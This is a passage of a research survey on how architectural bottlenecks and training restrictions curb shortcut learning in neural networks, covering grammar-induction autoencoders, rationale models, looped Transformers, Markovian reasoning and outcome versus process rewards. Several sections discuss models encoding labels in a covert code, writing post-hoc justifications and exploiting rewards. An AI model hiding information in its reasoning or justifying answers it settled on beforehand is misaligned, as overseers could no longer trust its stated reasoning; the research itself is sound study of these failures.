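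Predicting each word's tokens independently works for logical forms, but independence is too strong an assumption for tasks such as summarisation. In *Enhancing Structural Inductive Biases of Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Semantic Parsing and Beyond*, Lindemann (2025) later turned to a method that leaves the Transformer's architecture unchanged and adds a stage of pre-training on synthetic tasks, such as transforming syntax trees, before the model learns the real task. Lindemann reports that this also improves structural generalisation and is easier to apply to new tasks. Such a model has no bottleneck, so the synthetic training has to bias it towards the structured solution.

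### When an answer needs relations and content

The language designs above use content to choose the output, and numerical tasks can require content too. To continue 3, 5, 7, a network must detect the constant difference of 2, but it also needs the 7 to produce 9.

In *Beyond Transformers for Function Learning*, Segert and Cohen (2023) restore the content after the network has made its prediction. Their Transformer receives only the positions of the numbers and the differences between them. For the sequence 3, 5, 7, it predicts that the next number will differ from the earlier ones by 6, 4 and 2. A fixed calculation adds these differences to the original numbers, which gives three estimates of 9, and the model takes their median. For 103, 105, 107, the network receives the same differences and the calculation gives 109.

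Segert and Cohen report that this bottleneck, together with a learned limit on how far attention can reach, helped the Transformer extend curves beyond the points it was given. Because the network never receives the restored numbers, it can't use a shortcut based on absolute values, but it also couldn't learn that a curve always flattens out at 10.

Altabaa and colleagues use a more flexible arrangement for mathematics problems written as text, such as expanding polynomials and solving equations. An ordinary Transformer encoder processes the content alongside the Abstractor, and the decoder can attend to both. On all five types of problem they tested, this model was more accurate during training than a standard Transformer, including one enlarged to about the same number of parameters. In the best version, each item's symbol depended on the item's content, which weakens the bottleneck further.

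The decoder can read the encoder's vectors directly, so the model can use any shortcut that an ordinary Transformer can. Altabaa and colleagues measured accuracy only on problems from the same collection and planted no shortcuts like those of Yang and colleagues, so their results don't show whether the model used a shortcut.

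## Forcing a sentence through a compressed representation

The bottlenecks described so far all hide something the designer has chosen, such as a finished call, a company's name or the content of an item. A designer who doesn't know what to hide can instead limit how much information gets through. Any part of the input may then pass, but training penalizes every bit that does, so the model learns to pass only the bits that help enough to outweigh the penalty.

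### A price for every bit

Tishby and colleagues formalised this trade-off in 2000 as the information bottleneck. If X is the input, Y is what the model has to predict and Z is the representation in between, training should maximise

I(Z; Y) − β × I(Z; X)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one variable saves in describing the other. The formula favours a representation that contains a lot of information about the answer and little about the input, and β is the penalty for each bit of information about the input.

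Suppose X is one of 16 equally likely sentences, eight positive and eight negative, and Y is the sentiment. A representation that identifies the exact sentence scores 1 − 4β, one that keeps only the sentiment scores 1 − β, and one that keeps nothing scores 0. For any penalty β between 0 and 1, keeping only the sentiment scores highest. In the terms of *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), this representation is sufficient because it keeps everything about the sentiment, and minimal because it keeps nothing else.

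Bits count equally against a capacity limit whether they carry intended or unintended information. In our table of sums, the value that `double` returned always equals the answer, so passing one takes exactly as many bits as passing the other. A capacity limit helps only if the shortcut needs more bits than the intended route.

### From words to one root and back

Kemal and Lieck (2026), in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, tested whether compression can make a model discover grammar. They used an autoencoder, a network that learns without labelled data by compressing its input and then reconstructing it. Their autoencoder compresses a sentence by merging neighbouring words and phrases, and the merges form a binary tree.

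For "They run very fast", one possible sequence is:

1. The network turns each word into a latent, a vector of 32 numbers.
2. A small network called the merger combines the latents for "very" and "fast" into one latent of the same size. It then merges the result with "run", and that result with "They". The last latent is the root.
3. Another network, the unmerger, splits the root into two predicted latents and works down the same tree until it has one latent for each word.
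4. A single linear layer predicts a word from each of these latents.

When the tree is known, training minimises

L = γ × (reconstruction error) + η × (one-step error) + β × KL

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term penalizes information in the latent. Each number in a latent is a random draw from a distribution with its own mean and variance, and KL measures how far this distribution is from a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1. The average KL is an upper limit on the information the latent carries. A number with mean 2 and variance 0.1 has a KL of 2.7 nats, or about 3.9 bits. If a number always has mean 0 and variance 1, its KL is zero and it carries no information.

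The decoder receives only the root latent. If it also received the latent for "very fast", it could reconstruct those two words without using the root, and if it received the word latents, it wouldn't need the root at all. The sentence would then no longer have to fit into one vector, so a poor merge order would not make reconstruction worse.

The decoder also receives the tree, and the KL term doesn't penalize the information the tree carries. An eight-word sentence has 429 possible binary trees, so the choice of tree could carry up to 8.7 bits about the words. Kemal and Lieck don't measure whether their models use the tree to pass information about the words.

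The one-step error measures how well the unmerger recovers two latents immediately after the merger combines them. Kemal and Lieck detach the latents in this term, so backpropagation treats them as constants and adjusts only the unmerger. Otherwise, the encoder could lower the error by producing merges that are easy to undo but ignore the grammar, or by making all the latents small.

### Finding the tree

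At first there is no tree, so the model has to score all of them. It does this with a chart, a table with one cell for every run of neighbouring words. For each cell, the model tries every place where the run could divide in two, merges the two parts, unmerges the result and measures the error. A split scores higher if this error is small and if its two parts also have high scores. Adding up the possibilities cell by cell covers every tree without listing them. Training then minimises

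L = −λ × (score of the whole sentence) + γ × (reconstruction error) + β × KL

In the chart, Kemal and Lieck detach only the merged latent, so training also adjusts the latents of the two parts to make merges easier to undo. Their objective for known trees prevented this. The chart also uses the mean of each latent instead of a random sample. The KL term still pulls the means towards zero, but without noise, shrinking a vector doesn't remove information, because the next network can scale it back up. They also report no run without the KL term. Their results therefore show that this model can find grammar without labels, but not that the penalty on information is the cause.

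### Ninety-three per cent, after a lottery

The data came from an artificial grammar with 19 words in six categories. Sentences were two to eight words long. The training set had 1,510 sentences and the test set had 174, with no overlap. Most sentences were ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 correct trees, and 10.8 for eight-word sentences. Kemal and Lieck therefore counted any tree the grammar allowed as valid, even if it wasn't the one that had generated the sentence.

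| Source of trees | Valid, all lengths | Valid, eight words |
|---|---|---|
| Left-branching | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Random | 15.0% | 2.7% |
| Right-branching | 41.6% | 8.0% |
| Final model | 92.7% | 76–96% |

The figure for all lengths in the last row is an average over seven repetitions of the whole procedure, and the range for eight words covers three of those repetitions. The final model also reconstructed 92.7% of test sentences exactly. Its tree matched the one that generated the sentence only 49.4% of the time, which is unsurprising because many sentences have several correct trees.

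A single model was far less reliable. With the same settings, the share of valid trees ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the random starting point. Each repetition therefore trained 24 models and kept the eight whose trees most often agreed with those of the others. A vote among these eight determined which words belong together, and the resulting trees were used to train a new model with a larger latent and a much smaller penalty on information.

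Kemal and Lieck varied several parts of this procedure. Voting on individual phrases gave 93.3% valid training trees, compared with 86.7% for voting on whole trees, because good models often chose different correct trees for the same sentence. Using all 24 models instead of the best eight lowered the average to 88.6% and the worst repetition from 84% to 63%. The median single model scored between 32.8% and 55.2%, depending on how the chart picked a latent for each run of words, but the final models all reached at least 94.8%.

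Kemal and Lieck did not use correct trees in training, but they chose the number eight after seeing scores based on those trees. They estimate that a rule fixed beforehand would have lowered the score by about five points.

The strict bottleneck may itself cause the results to vary so much between runs. DIORA, an earlier autoencoder, predicts each word from its context without forcing the whole sentence through a single root vector. According to Kemal and Lieck, it found trees in newspaper text with an F1 of 55.7, compared with 16.5 for right-branching trees, and varied by only about half a point between runs. They suspect that their own model's single root vector causes its instability, but they haven't tested this.

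### Are grammatical phrases the cheapest code?

Kemal and Lieck assume that merging a sentence along its grammatical phrases compresses it into one vector with the fewest bits. But for perfect reconstruction, the root vector must contain enough information to identify the whole sentence, whichever tree is used, so the choice of tree can save bits only at the nodes below the root.

Suppose a language has four subjects, four verbs and four adverbs, and each verb occurs with only one of the adverbs. Any subject can go with any verb, and all 16 sentences are equally likely. Merging the verb and adverb first produces a latent that needs 2 bits, while merging the subject and verb first produces one that needs 4. The root needs 4 bits either way, so the grammatical tree, which merges the verb and adverb first, needs fewer bits in total. If every verb could occur with every adverb, both trees would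 need the same number of bits. If each subject had its own verb and the adverbs varied freely, merging the subject and verb first would need fewer. Compression favours merging words that predict each other, and these are often but not always in the same phrase.

An experiment with longer training gives some evidence against the assumption. Kemal and Lieck took four models that had already learned the grammar, restarted the learning rate, and continued training to 15,000 steps with the same penalty on information.

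| Model | Valid trees, before → after | Exact reconstruction, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 89.7% → 86.2% | 9.2% → 64.9% |
| 74 | 99.4% → 96.6% | 17.2% → 64.4% |
| 93 | 100.0% → 32.8% | 5.7% → 85.1% |
| 134 | 100.0% → 100.0% | 16.7% → 71.3% |

Model 93 reconstructed sentences best after most of its trees had become ungrammatical. With a smoother schedule, it kept 79.9% valid trees but reconstructed only 71.8% of sentences. This is one model out of four, but it shows that training can find a better code in mostly ungrammatical trees. The final model reconstructed 92.7% of sentences using grammatical trees, so good reconstruction is possible with them too, though this model had a larger latent and didn't have to search for the trees. Training the final model on right-branching or random trees would be a more direct test.

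The reconstruction task of Shi and colleagues is the closest to such a test on real English. Right-branching trees had an advantage because they suit a left-to-right decoder. But that advantage doesn't explain why balanced trees (49.4 BLEU) and left-branching trees (48.0) also beat the parser's trees (44.3). ST-Gumbel, which could choose its own trees to help reconstruction, scored only 39.5.

### When the latent tree does no work

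Another risk is that the model fits the data well without using the latent structure at all. The recurrent neural network grammars in the experiments by Kuncoro and colleagues learned from labelled trees. Kim, Rush and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*, trained a simplified version without labels. A parser proposes trees for each sentence, and a generator assigns a probability to the tree and sentence together. Training maximises

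log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

where x is the sentence, z is the tree, q is the parser's distribution over trees and p is the generator's. The KL term is zero whenever the two distributions match, whatever trees they favour. If both always branch to the right, this term costs nothing and the generator works much like an ordinary recurrent language model. Kim and colleagues write that there is "little pressure for non-trivial tree structure to emerge".

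Their early attempts did collapse. A parser that built the tree step by step, with access to the whole sentence, always produced left-branching trees. They replaced it with a parser that scores each possible phrase separately and adds up the scores, so a phrase's score can't depend on which others the parser picks. They also phased in parts of the objective during the first two passes through the data, then stopped training the parser.

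| Trees | Perplexity (lower is better) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary language model) | 93.2 | – |
| Left-branching | 100.9 | 10.3 |
| Random | 113.2 | 17.0 |
| Right-branching | 93.3 | 34.8 |
| Learned without labels | 90.6 | 40.7 |
| Learned from labelled trees | 88.7 | 68.1 |

In these English results, always branching right raised perplexity by only 2.7 points over the learned trees, which shows why a model can easily collapse. The remedies prevented a complete collapse, but the learned trees were still closer to right-branching trees (an F1 of 68.3) than to the correct ones. They also depended on punctuation. When Kim and colleagues removed it from the data, the model no longer beat right-branching trees.

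A latent variable can also degenerate while the trees still vary. A probabilistic grammar builds sentences from rules such as A → B C, each with a probability, and a phrase's symbol is the only link between the words inside it and the rest of the sentence. With 30 phrase symbols, that link can carry at most 4.9 bits. Park and Kim (2025), in *Probability Distribution Collapse*, found that when a neural network calculates the rule probabilities, many symbols end up with nearly identical probabilities for their rules. One pair of symbols shared 71% of their most-used rules. Such symbols are almost interchangeable, so the bottleneck carries less information than its designers intended.

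Park and Kim trace the collapse to several causes, including small networks, units that get stuck at zero, and vector lengths shared by all rules with the same right-hand side. Because of this sharing, changing one symbol's rules can change another's. They enlarged the network, replaced the units and fixed the lengths. These changes alone lowered the average F1 on English from 52.3 to 46.2. They raised F1 only when parse trees guided the training, from 68.3 to 69.4 with trees from three other unsupervised parsers and from 72.6 to 73.7 with correct trees.

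More distinct symbols therefore allow the grammar to learn better rules, but they don't determine which rules it learns. Distinctness is also only loosely linked to parsing. With 30 phrase symbols and the same guidance, the fix did not make the rules that determine the tree's shape more distinct, and the improvement was in the rules that produce words. The fix did make the grammar more compact. With 90 phrase symbols, it scored 70.2, slightly above the 69.6 of another guided grammar with 4,500.

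### Concepts that carry extra information

A latent variable can also carry more than its designers intended. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it and Y is the label.

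*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a model labels handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". If all ten digits are equally common, even a model with perfect yes-or-no concepts can get only 60% right, because it has to guess on the other eight digits. But the network that predicts the concepts passes on probabilities. If it gives a 5 a 2% chance of being a 3 and a 6 only 0.1%, the network that predicts the label can learn that 2% means odd. Rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1 removes this signal, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that a weaker form of leakage remains. It classes this kind of leakage as shortcut learning.

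### A choice of words as a code

Rationale models compress a text into a few of its own words instead of named concepts. A network called the generator selects the words, and a predictor receives only those words and predicts the label. The selected words, or rationale, are supposed to show what the prediction depends on. But the generator reads the whole text, so it can work out the label and signal it through its choice of words, a code that acts as a global shortcut. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) points out that such a model in effect decides from the entire document.

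Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) give a minimal example in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. If the generator selects the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, the predictor can classify every review correctly from the position of the selected word, even though the word itself explains nothing. Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023) explain in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* that a network that infers a latent structure learns only through the network that uses it. So once the predictor can infer the label from the word's position, the training signal it passes back favours selecting words this way.

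Yu and colleagues found signs of this in reviews of how beers look. When they allowed only very short rationales, the generator tended to select colour words. For a positive review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it chose "dark-brown/black color". They suspect that it used some colours to mean "positive" and others to mean "negative". Predictions from these rationales generalised poorly, with 76.4% accuracy compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full reviews.

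The problem became worse when researchers gave the generator a label that another network had predicted from the full text. To detect the problem, they trained a separate predictor on the words the generator had left out. This predictor should do badly if the rationale contains the real evidence.

As a remedy, they added such a predictor to the training and penalised the generator unless the selected words predicted the label better than the remaining words by a set margin. This penalises a generator that selects only a code, because it leaves the evidence among the remaining words.

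| Generator | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the review | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| The same, with the remedy | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Also receives a predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with the remedy | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The generator with a predicted label was almost as accurate as a model that read everything (87.1%), but it left nearly all the evidence out of the rationale. The remedy lowered its accuracy slightly and brought much of the evidence into the rationale. On longer reviews, where people had marked the relevant passages, the share of selected words inside those passages rose from 68.4% to 85.7%.

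But the remaining words still predicted the label 73.6% of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time. The remedy also doesn't prevent the generator from using a code. A generator allowed more words than the evidence needs could select the evidence and still add a full stop to mark positive reviews.

Prediction accuracy may not reveal the problem at all. Before training, *FR* (2022) biased generators towards encoding the label. As the bias grew, the F1 overlap between the rationales and the words people had marked fell from 43.9 to 8.8, while accuracy went from 87.2% to 87.6%. When the generator and predictor shared one encoder, the F1 fell only from 59.6 to 51.0.

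Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, train another network to find words in each review that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, this network can select full stops from negative reviews. The predictor then learns to give both labels equal probability when it receives those words, so the full stop no longer indicates a positive review. Adding this training to the standard rationale model improved the overlap with the marked words in all nine beer-review settings where they tried it, by as much as nine points, from 48.8 to 57.8.

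## Limiting what passes between reasoning steps

When a task takes several steps, designers can restrict what each step passes to the next. Without such a limit, training may do little to make the model take the steps at all. For example, to answer who married the performer of the song "Imagine", a model should first identify the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. But if "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often appear together in the training data, the model can link them directly with equally low error on the answer. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), such links can inflate scores on factual questions. Arithmetic is less prone to this problem, but models may use shallow rules there too.

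An ordinary Transformer can make such jumps because each layer has its own parameters and can learn its own special-purpose rule. One remedy is to reuse the same block of layers, so that every step has to apply the same rule. Another is to let only a short written text pass from the question to the answer. Unlike the short text, repetition limits the rules a step can apply but not the information it can use, because the repeated block still has access to the whole input on every pass.

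### A chain of variables

Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, compared BERT, which has separate parameters in each layer, with ALBERT, a version of BERT that shares one set of parameters across all its layers. The task was a form of LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations), in which each clause defines a variable using the one before it:

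a = spin, b = a ∘ val, c = b ∘ reflect, d = c ∘ reflect

The words stand for ways of turning or flipping a triangle. Here `val` keeps the current value and `reflect` swaps `spin` with `mirror`, so the four values are `spin`, `spin`, `mirror` and `spin`. The model receives the clauses in random order and must give the value of each variable.

The intended method is to compute b, then c, then d. But d depends only on the starting value and on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, so a network could find d by counting the swaps, without computing b or c.

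Redman and colleagues trained ALBERT and BERT from scratch on chains of four variables and tested them on chains of six. Both reached 100% accuracy on the fourth variable. ALBERT also did well on the fifth and sixth, while BERT scored about 50%, no better than guessing between the two possible values.

Varying the number of layers suggested that BERT and ALBERT solved the chains differently. BERT could learn the four-variable chains with only two layers, if it had enough attention heads. Two layers are too few to work out b, c and d one layer at a time, so this network must have combined clauses. ALBERT needed at least four layers for the fourth variable and six for nearly perfect accuracy on the fifth, which is roughly what a step-by-step method would require.

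Attention patterns in smaller versions of the models supported the same conclusion. In ALBERT, each clause attended mostly to the clause before it, as it would in a loop that updates one variable at a time. In BERT's later layers, attention from all the outputs converged on a single token in the first clause. Redman and colleagues interpret BERT's pattern as a shortcut, though they don't identify the rule it used. They also acknowledge that attention patterns alone can't prove that ALBERT runs a loop.

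ALBERT has far fewer parameters than BERT, which could itself favour a simpler rule. In earlier work on LEGO, Zhang and colleagues trained a "thin" BERT with about as many parameters as ALBERT, and it failed even on chains of the training length. Redman and colleagues conclude that parameter count is unlikely to explain the difference. But the thin BERT never learned the task, so its failure isn't evidence of how a small BERT that had learned it would generalise. Stronger evidence is that none of the smaller BERTs that Redman and colleagues tested generalised as well as the full ALBERT.

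### Learning further tasks

In the same study, the models then trained on two more tasks with the same structure but different pairs of values. ALBERT learned the new tasks faster than the first, which suggests that it reused its method. BERT benefited less, and in one of its four runs it failed to learn the new tasks at all.

Both models forgot the earlier tasks almost completely. Mixing in 1% of the old examples nearly prevented this in the smaller versions of both models, so forgetting doesn't distinguish the loop from the shortcut.

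In a harder test, Redman and colleagues designed three tasks that shared one value, then tested the models on chains that crossed from one task to another. With old examples mixed into its training, ALBERT got nearly 60% of the fifth variables right, compared with 85% when it trained on crossing chains from the start. When each new stage of training joined old and new tasks within the same chain, ALBERT came close to 85%. BERT did not catch up with a version trained on crossing chains from the start. Redman and colleagues think the first stage of training had entrenched BERT's shortcut.

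### Eighty hops that were really a few

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied recurrent-depth Transformers, which pass their vectors through the same block of layers several times. Most of their models used a block of four layers. If h⁽ʳ⁾ stands for the vectors after r passes and f for the block, then

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾)

The number of passes can be larger in testing than in training. Each question gives a starting entity and a list of relations, such as "Imagine, performer, spouse", where each relation counts as one hop. The model must name the final entity without writing down the ones in between.

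Repeating a block of layers helped on two-hop questions. The training data included some facts only on their own, never as part of a two-hop question, and the test combined these facts. An ordinary eight-layer Transformer found the middle entity only in its last layers, too late to use it for the second hop, so it didn't find the final entity. A four-layer block used twice can look up the same facts on both passes, and it learned to answer these questions.

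Results on longer chains at first seemed even better, as models trained on up to 40 hops also did well on 80. This implied that a single layer was resolving several hops, so Kohli and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state to find out what the answer depends on.

They ran a 60-hop question and a second, random question of the same length, and stored the vectors from both runs. They then replaced one vector at a time in the first run with its counterpart from the second, and measured how far the correct answer still scored above the closest wrong one. The large effects came from the last few relations, whereas a model that followed the whole chain should be sensitive to changes early in it.

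The last few relations in a chain can reveal the answer when they lead to the same entity from many starting points. Suppose Ann and Bob report to Cat, Cat reports to Dan, and the data list Dan as his own manager. The manager of anyone's manager is then Dan. A model can learn to answer "Dan" whenever a question ends in "manager, manager", no matter how many relations come before. Adding hops to the front of such a question doesn't make it harder, so a correct answer to an 80-hop question doesn't show that the model reasoned through 80 steps.

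Using the same block on every pass did not prevent this shortcut, because the last few relations were available on every pass.

### Relations that never merge

Kohli and colleagues removed the shortcut by making each relation in the data a random permutation of 200 entities, so no two entities lead to the same one. For example, if Ann's mentor is Bob, Bob's is Cat, Cat's is Dan and Dan's is Ann, then "the mentor of the mentor" is a different person for each starting point. Knowing only the last few relations now leaves all 200 answers possible, so the model needs the starting entity and every relation. The new data force the model to use the whole chain, but it could still combine relations in groups instead of following the chain one hop at a time.

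Training started with short chains and added a hop whenever the model reached 95% accuracy on new questions of the current length. A model that made six passes through its block in training learned chains of up to 13 hops and could handle 17 with extra passes in testing. A model trained with eight passes learned up to 16 hops and could handle 24. When all the models trained on at most 12 hops, the six-pass model reached 14 and the eight-pass model 19. In these comparisons, the models therefore generalised to chains at most about 60% longer than those in training, less than the doubling that the first data had suggested.

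All the models needed more passes than in training to do well on longer chains, but too many passes lowered accuracy, an effect known as overthinking. Varying the number of passes during training reduced this effect. Ordinary Transformers with 8, 16 or 24 layers did not generalise to longer chains at all.

The pace of learning also suggests that the models had found a general rule. One model needed over 1.3 million training updates to master four hops, then reached 19 hops with very few more. But these results depended on initializing each block to leave its input unchanged. With standard random initialization, five runs of the same five-pass model varied widely, and one did not benefit from extra passes.

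### Reasoning text as the only route

A repeated block hides its intermediate results inside vectors. Chain-of-thought writes them out, but a model that can still read the question may ignore what it has written. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, close this direct route by splitting the task into two stages:

1. The model reads the question and writes a reasoning text of limited length, for example 100 tokens for a school mathematics problem.
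2. The same model predicts the answer from the reasoning text alone.

Backpropagation can't pass through the choice of words, so they train the first stage by reinforcement learning. The reward is

R = ln π(answer | text) − ln π′(answer | text′)

where π is the probability that the trained model gives the correct answer, and π′ is the probability that an untrained copy gives it after writing its own text. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. A penalty for departing from the original model's way of writing discourages the model from inventing a private code.

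Before the training, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave general advice about addition when asked to add fifteen numbers. Afterward, it wrote out running totals, beginning with 1 + 47 = 48 and 48 + 35 = 83.

Viteri and colleagues compared this model with one that had the same training but could still read the question when it answered.

| Task | Before training | Text only | Question and text |
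|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Simpler word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Removing the question lowered the average score by 3.6 points, mostly because of MMLU. The drop on GSM8K may be partly due to the training method, since a simpler version of the text-only training scored 62.2% on that benchmark.

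The text was damaged by deleting tokens, replacing characters or cutting off one end, to measure how much the answers depended on it. Averaged over all types of damage, the text-only model lost more points than the model that also saw the question: 25.0 more on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 more on SVAMP and about 5 more on GSM8K and MMLU. Part of this difference follows from the design, because the text-only model can't use the question to make up for damaged text.

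On the sums, the text-only model was slightly less sensitive to damage to its text than the model that also had the question. Replacing 20% of the characters cut each model's correct answers by about half. A model may therefore depend on its text when a calculation is too long to do without writing, even if the question is still available.

The first stage allows a global shortcut, because the model reads the whole question before it writes. It could work out the answer immediately and then write a plausible justification. Viteri and colleagues say that the length limit and the penalty make this unlikely, but they claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer, not that it shows how the model found it. They also found that Llama's texts increasingly helped other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, predict the answers. This is good evidence that Llama wasn't using a private code,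 but a text that stated the answer and then defended it would also help other models.

### Four models in a relay

No part of a system can jump straight to the answer if none of them reads the whole question. Marincat (2026) tested this in *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* with four copies of a small language model connected in sequence. The first copy reads a starting number from 0 to 16, and each of the others applies one operation described in words, or passes the number on if there is none. All the arithmetic is modulo 17. Each copy can send only two vectors, of 896 numbers each, to the next.

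Marincat trained ten pairs of these systems. Both systems in a pair had the same starting parameters and training examples. In one, each copy could attend only to its own part of the problem, while in the other, every copy could attend to all four parts. The test used new sequences of operations in new wordings.

| What each copy can read | Two operations | Three operations |
|---|---|---|
| Its own part (ten systems) | 80–99% | 58–93% |
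| The whole problem (nine systems) | 5–11% | 6–10% |
| The whole problem (the tenth system) | 57% | 84% |

Guessing would score about 6%. All ten unrestricted systems fitted the two-operation training sequences perfectly, but nine of them failed on new ones.

Some new sequences have the same overall effect as a training sequence (adding 3 and then 4 is the same as adding 2 and then 5), so a system could recall that effect from memory. On three-operation sequences whose overall effect was also new, the restricted systems that Marincat could retest still scored 55–91%.

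Marincat replaced messages with ones from other problems to find out what the copies sent each other. In six restricted systems, a message from a problem with the same intermediate number preserved 94–100% of the correct answers. A message for a different number usually changed the answer to the one that number implied, so the messages worked much like the number itself. In the successful unrestricted system, the same-number replacement preserved only 12–25% of correct answers. That system also needed its messages, but they evidently depended on other details of the problem.

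Besides hiding information, the restriction showed each copy which operation was its own, which may also have helped. Nothing in the unrestricted systems did this. Marincat points out that a fair test of hiding alone would mark each copy's operation in both versions. The restricted systems also fell to chance when Marincat let their copies read everything, so what they had learned worked only with the restriction in place. The experiment formally failed one of its preset criteria because the restricted systems' median on three operations was 69.88%, below the required 70%.

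### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning for reasoning often uses an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A process reward also scores the steps. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), process rewards give more detailed feedback but are harder to collect, and models can exploit them more easily if the scoring is flawed.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that outcome rewards favour shortcuts. Their first theorem assumes that a shortcut is much easier to learn than the reasoning a problem requires, and that on the training data, once the shortcut is known, the reasoning adds nothing to the prediction of the reward. A model that represents only the shortcut can then earn as much reward as one that also represents the reasoning.

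This follows from the first assumption. The further claim that training will favour the model with only S depends on the second assumption and on a general tendency of training to favour easier features. LaBonte and Muthukumar derived such a tendency from a particular training algorithm for their small network, but Chen and colleagues do not. The theorem also doesn't show how often real training data meet the first assumption.

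The second theorem concerns a model that has already learned the shortcut. Its average error on new kinds of problem is at least

(1 − η) × δ

where η is the share of problem types on which the shortcut still works, and δ is the least average error on the rest. If η is 0.8 and δ is 0.5, the error is at least 0.1, however many training examples of the same kind the model receives.

Under the third theorem, process rewards exclude the shortcut if it can't produce valid steps. The result depends mostly on this condition, which some shortcuts don't meet. Yang and colleagues trained their full-trace Transformer on every correct step of its sums, but it still learned to copy an earlier value as the answer. Scoring each step would not have exposed this during training, because the copied value was always right there.

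Chen and colleagues changed the rules of 472 mathematics problems. For example, if addition comes before multiplication, 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14. The table compares models trained with outcome supervision to models trained with process supervision.

| Model | Supervision | Usual rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| | Process | 69.9% | 58.7% |
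| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| | Process | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| | Process | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Process supervision made little difference under the usual rules but a large one under the changed rules. Some models trained with outcome supervision restated the new rule correctly but still calculated in the usual order.

These results show that process supervision helped, but not that outcome rewards caused the problem. The habit of doing multiplication first comes from pre-training. Chen and colleagues report no scores from before the reward training, so the models might already have been just as bad at following the changed rules.

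Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured models before and after training with outcome rewards. They cut the reasoning text off at each token and compared the probability of the model's answer at that point with its probability after the full text. An average difference near zero means the model had effectively settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

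For a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, the answer's dependence on the reasoning text fell during training on 19 of 40 tasks. On tasks where the final answer depended little on the text, and the text was too vague for another model to recover the answer, training the model to answer directly worked about as well as training it with reasoning. On the other tasks, training with reasoning did 18 points better. Outcome rewards didn't always weaken the link between text and answer, but they did little to maintain it when the model could manage without the text. A weak link doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because it may have applied the intended rule internally.

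Yu and colleagues found two ways to make a model's answers depend more on its reasoning. On eight tasks where this dependence was close to zero, they first trained the model on 64 reasoning texts from a stronger model, without the final answers. After training with outcome rewards, its dependence score was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without these texts, and its accuracy was also higher. The second method, which needed no such texts, added the dependence score to the reward. This made the model rely more on its reasoning and left accuracy about the same.

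## Whether the gains carry over to natural language, and what they cost

Most experiments that support bottlenecks use artificial languages, small networks or both. Anyone who wants a parser or translator for ordinary text also needs to know how much a restriction reduces accuracy on familiar sentences, and whether more varied training data would produce the same gains. COGS gives the most detailed comparison, because researchers have tested both structured parsers and unrestricted networks on it, case by case.

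### Structured parsers on COGS

*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, 2022) compares BART with the AM parser, which builds a graph of a sentence's meaning. For each word, a neural network picks a small piece of graph and decides which other piece it attaches to, and fixed rules then put the pieces together. In "The cake on the table burned", the piece for "burned" has an empty slot for the thing that burns, and the piece for "cake" should fill it. BERT supplies the word vectors, so the encoder can still use the whole sentence, but the network can build its output only by attaching one piece to another.

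| Model | Subject phrases | Nested clauses | Nested phrases | Lexical cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% | 63% |
| BART | 0% | 0% | 10% | 99% | 83% |
| AM parser | 49% | 100% | 41% | 100% | 94% |
| AM parser with word distances | 78% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| LeAR, another compositional parser | 93% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |

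The lexical column leaves out two cases with names as objects, where BART scored 55% and 86%. Pre-training on large amounts of text solved most of the lexical cases for BART but almost none of the structural ones.

The AM parser's lead depends on being given the distance between words. Weißenhorn and colleagues added this information so that the parser could learn a convention in COGS, which always attaches a phrase like "on the table" to the noun just before it. Ordinary English does not always do this. With the added distances, the parser's score on nested phrases rose from 41% to 99%.

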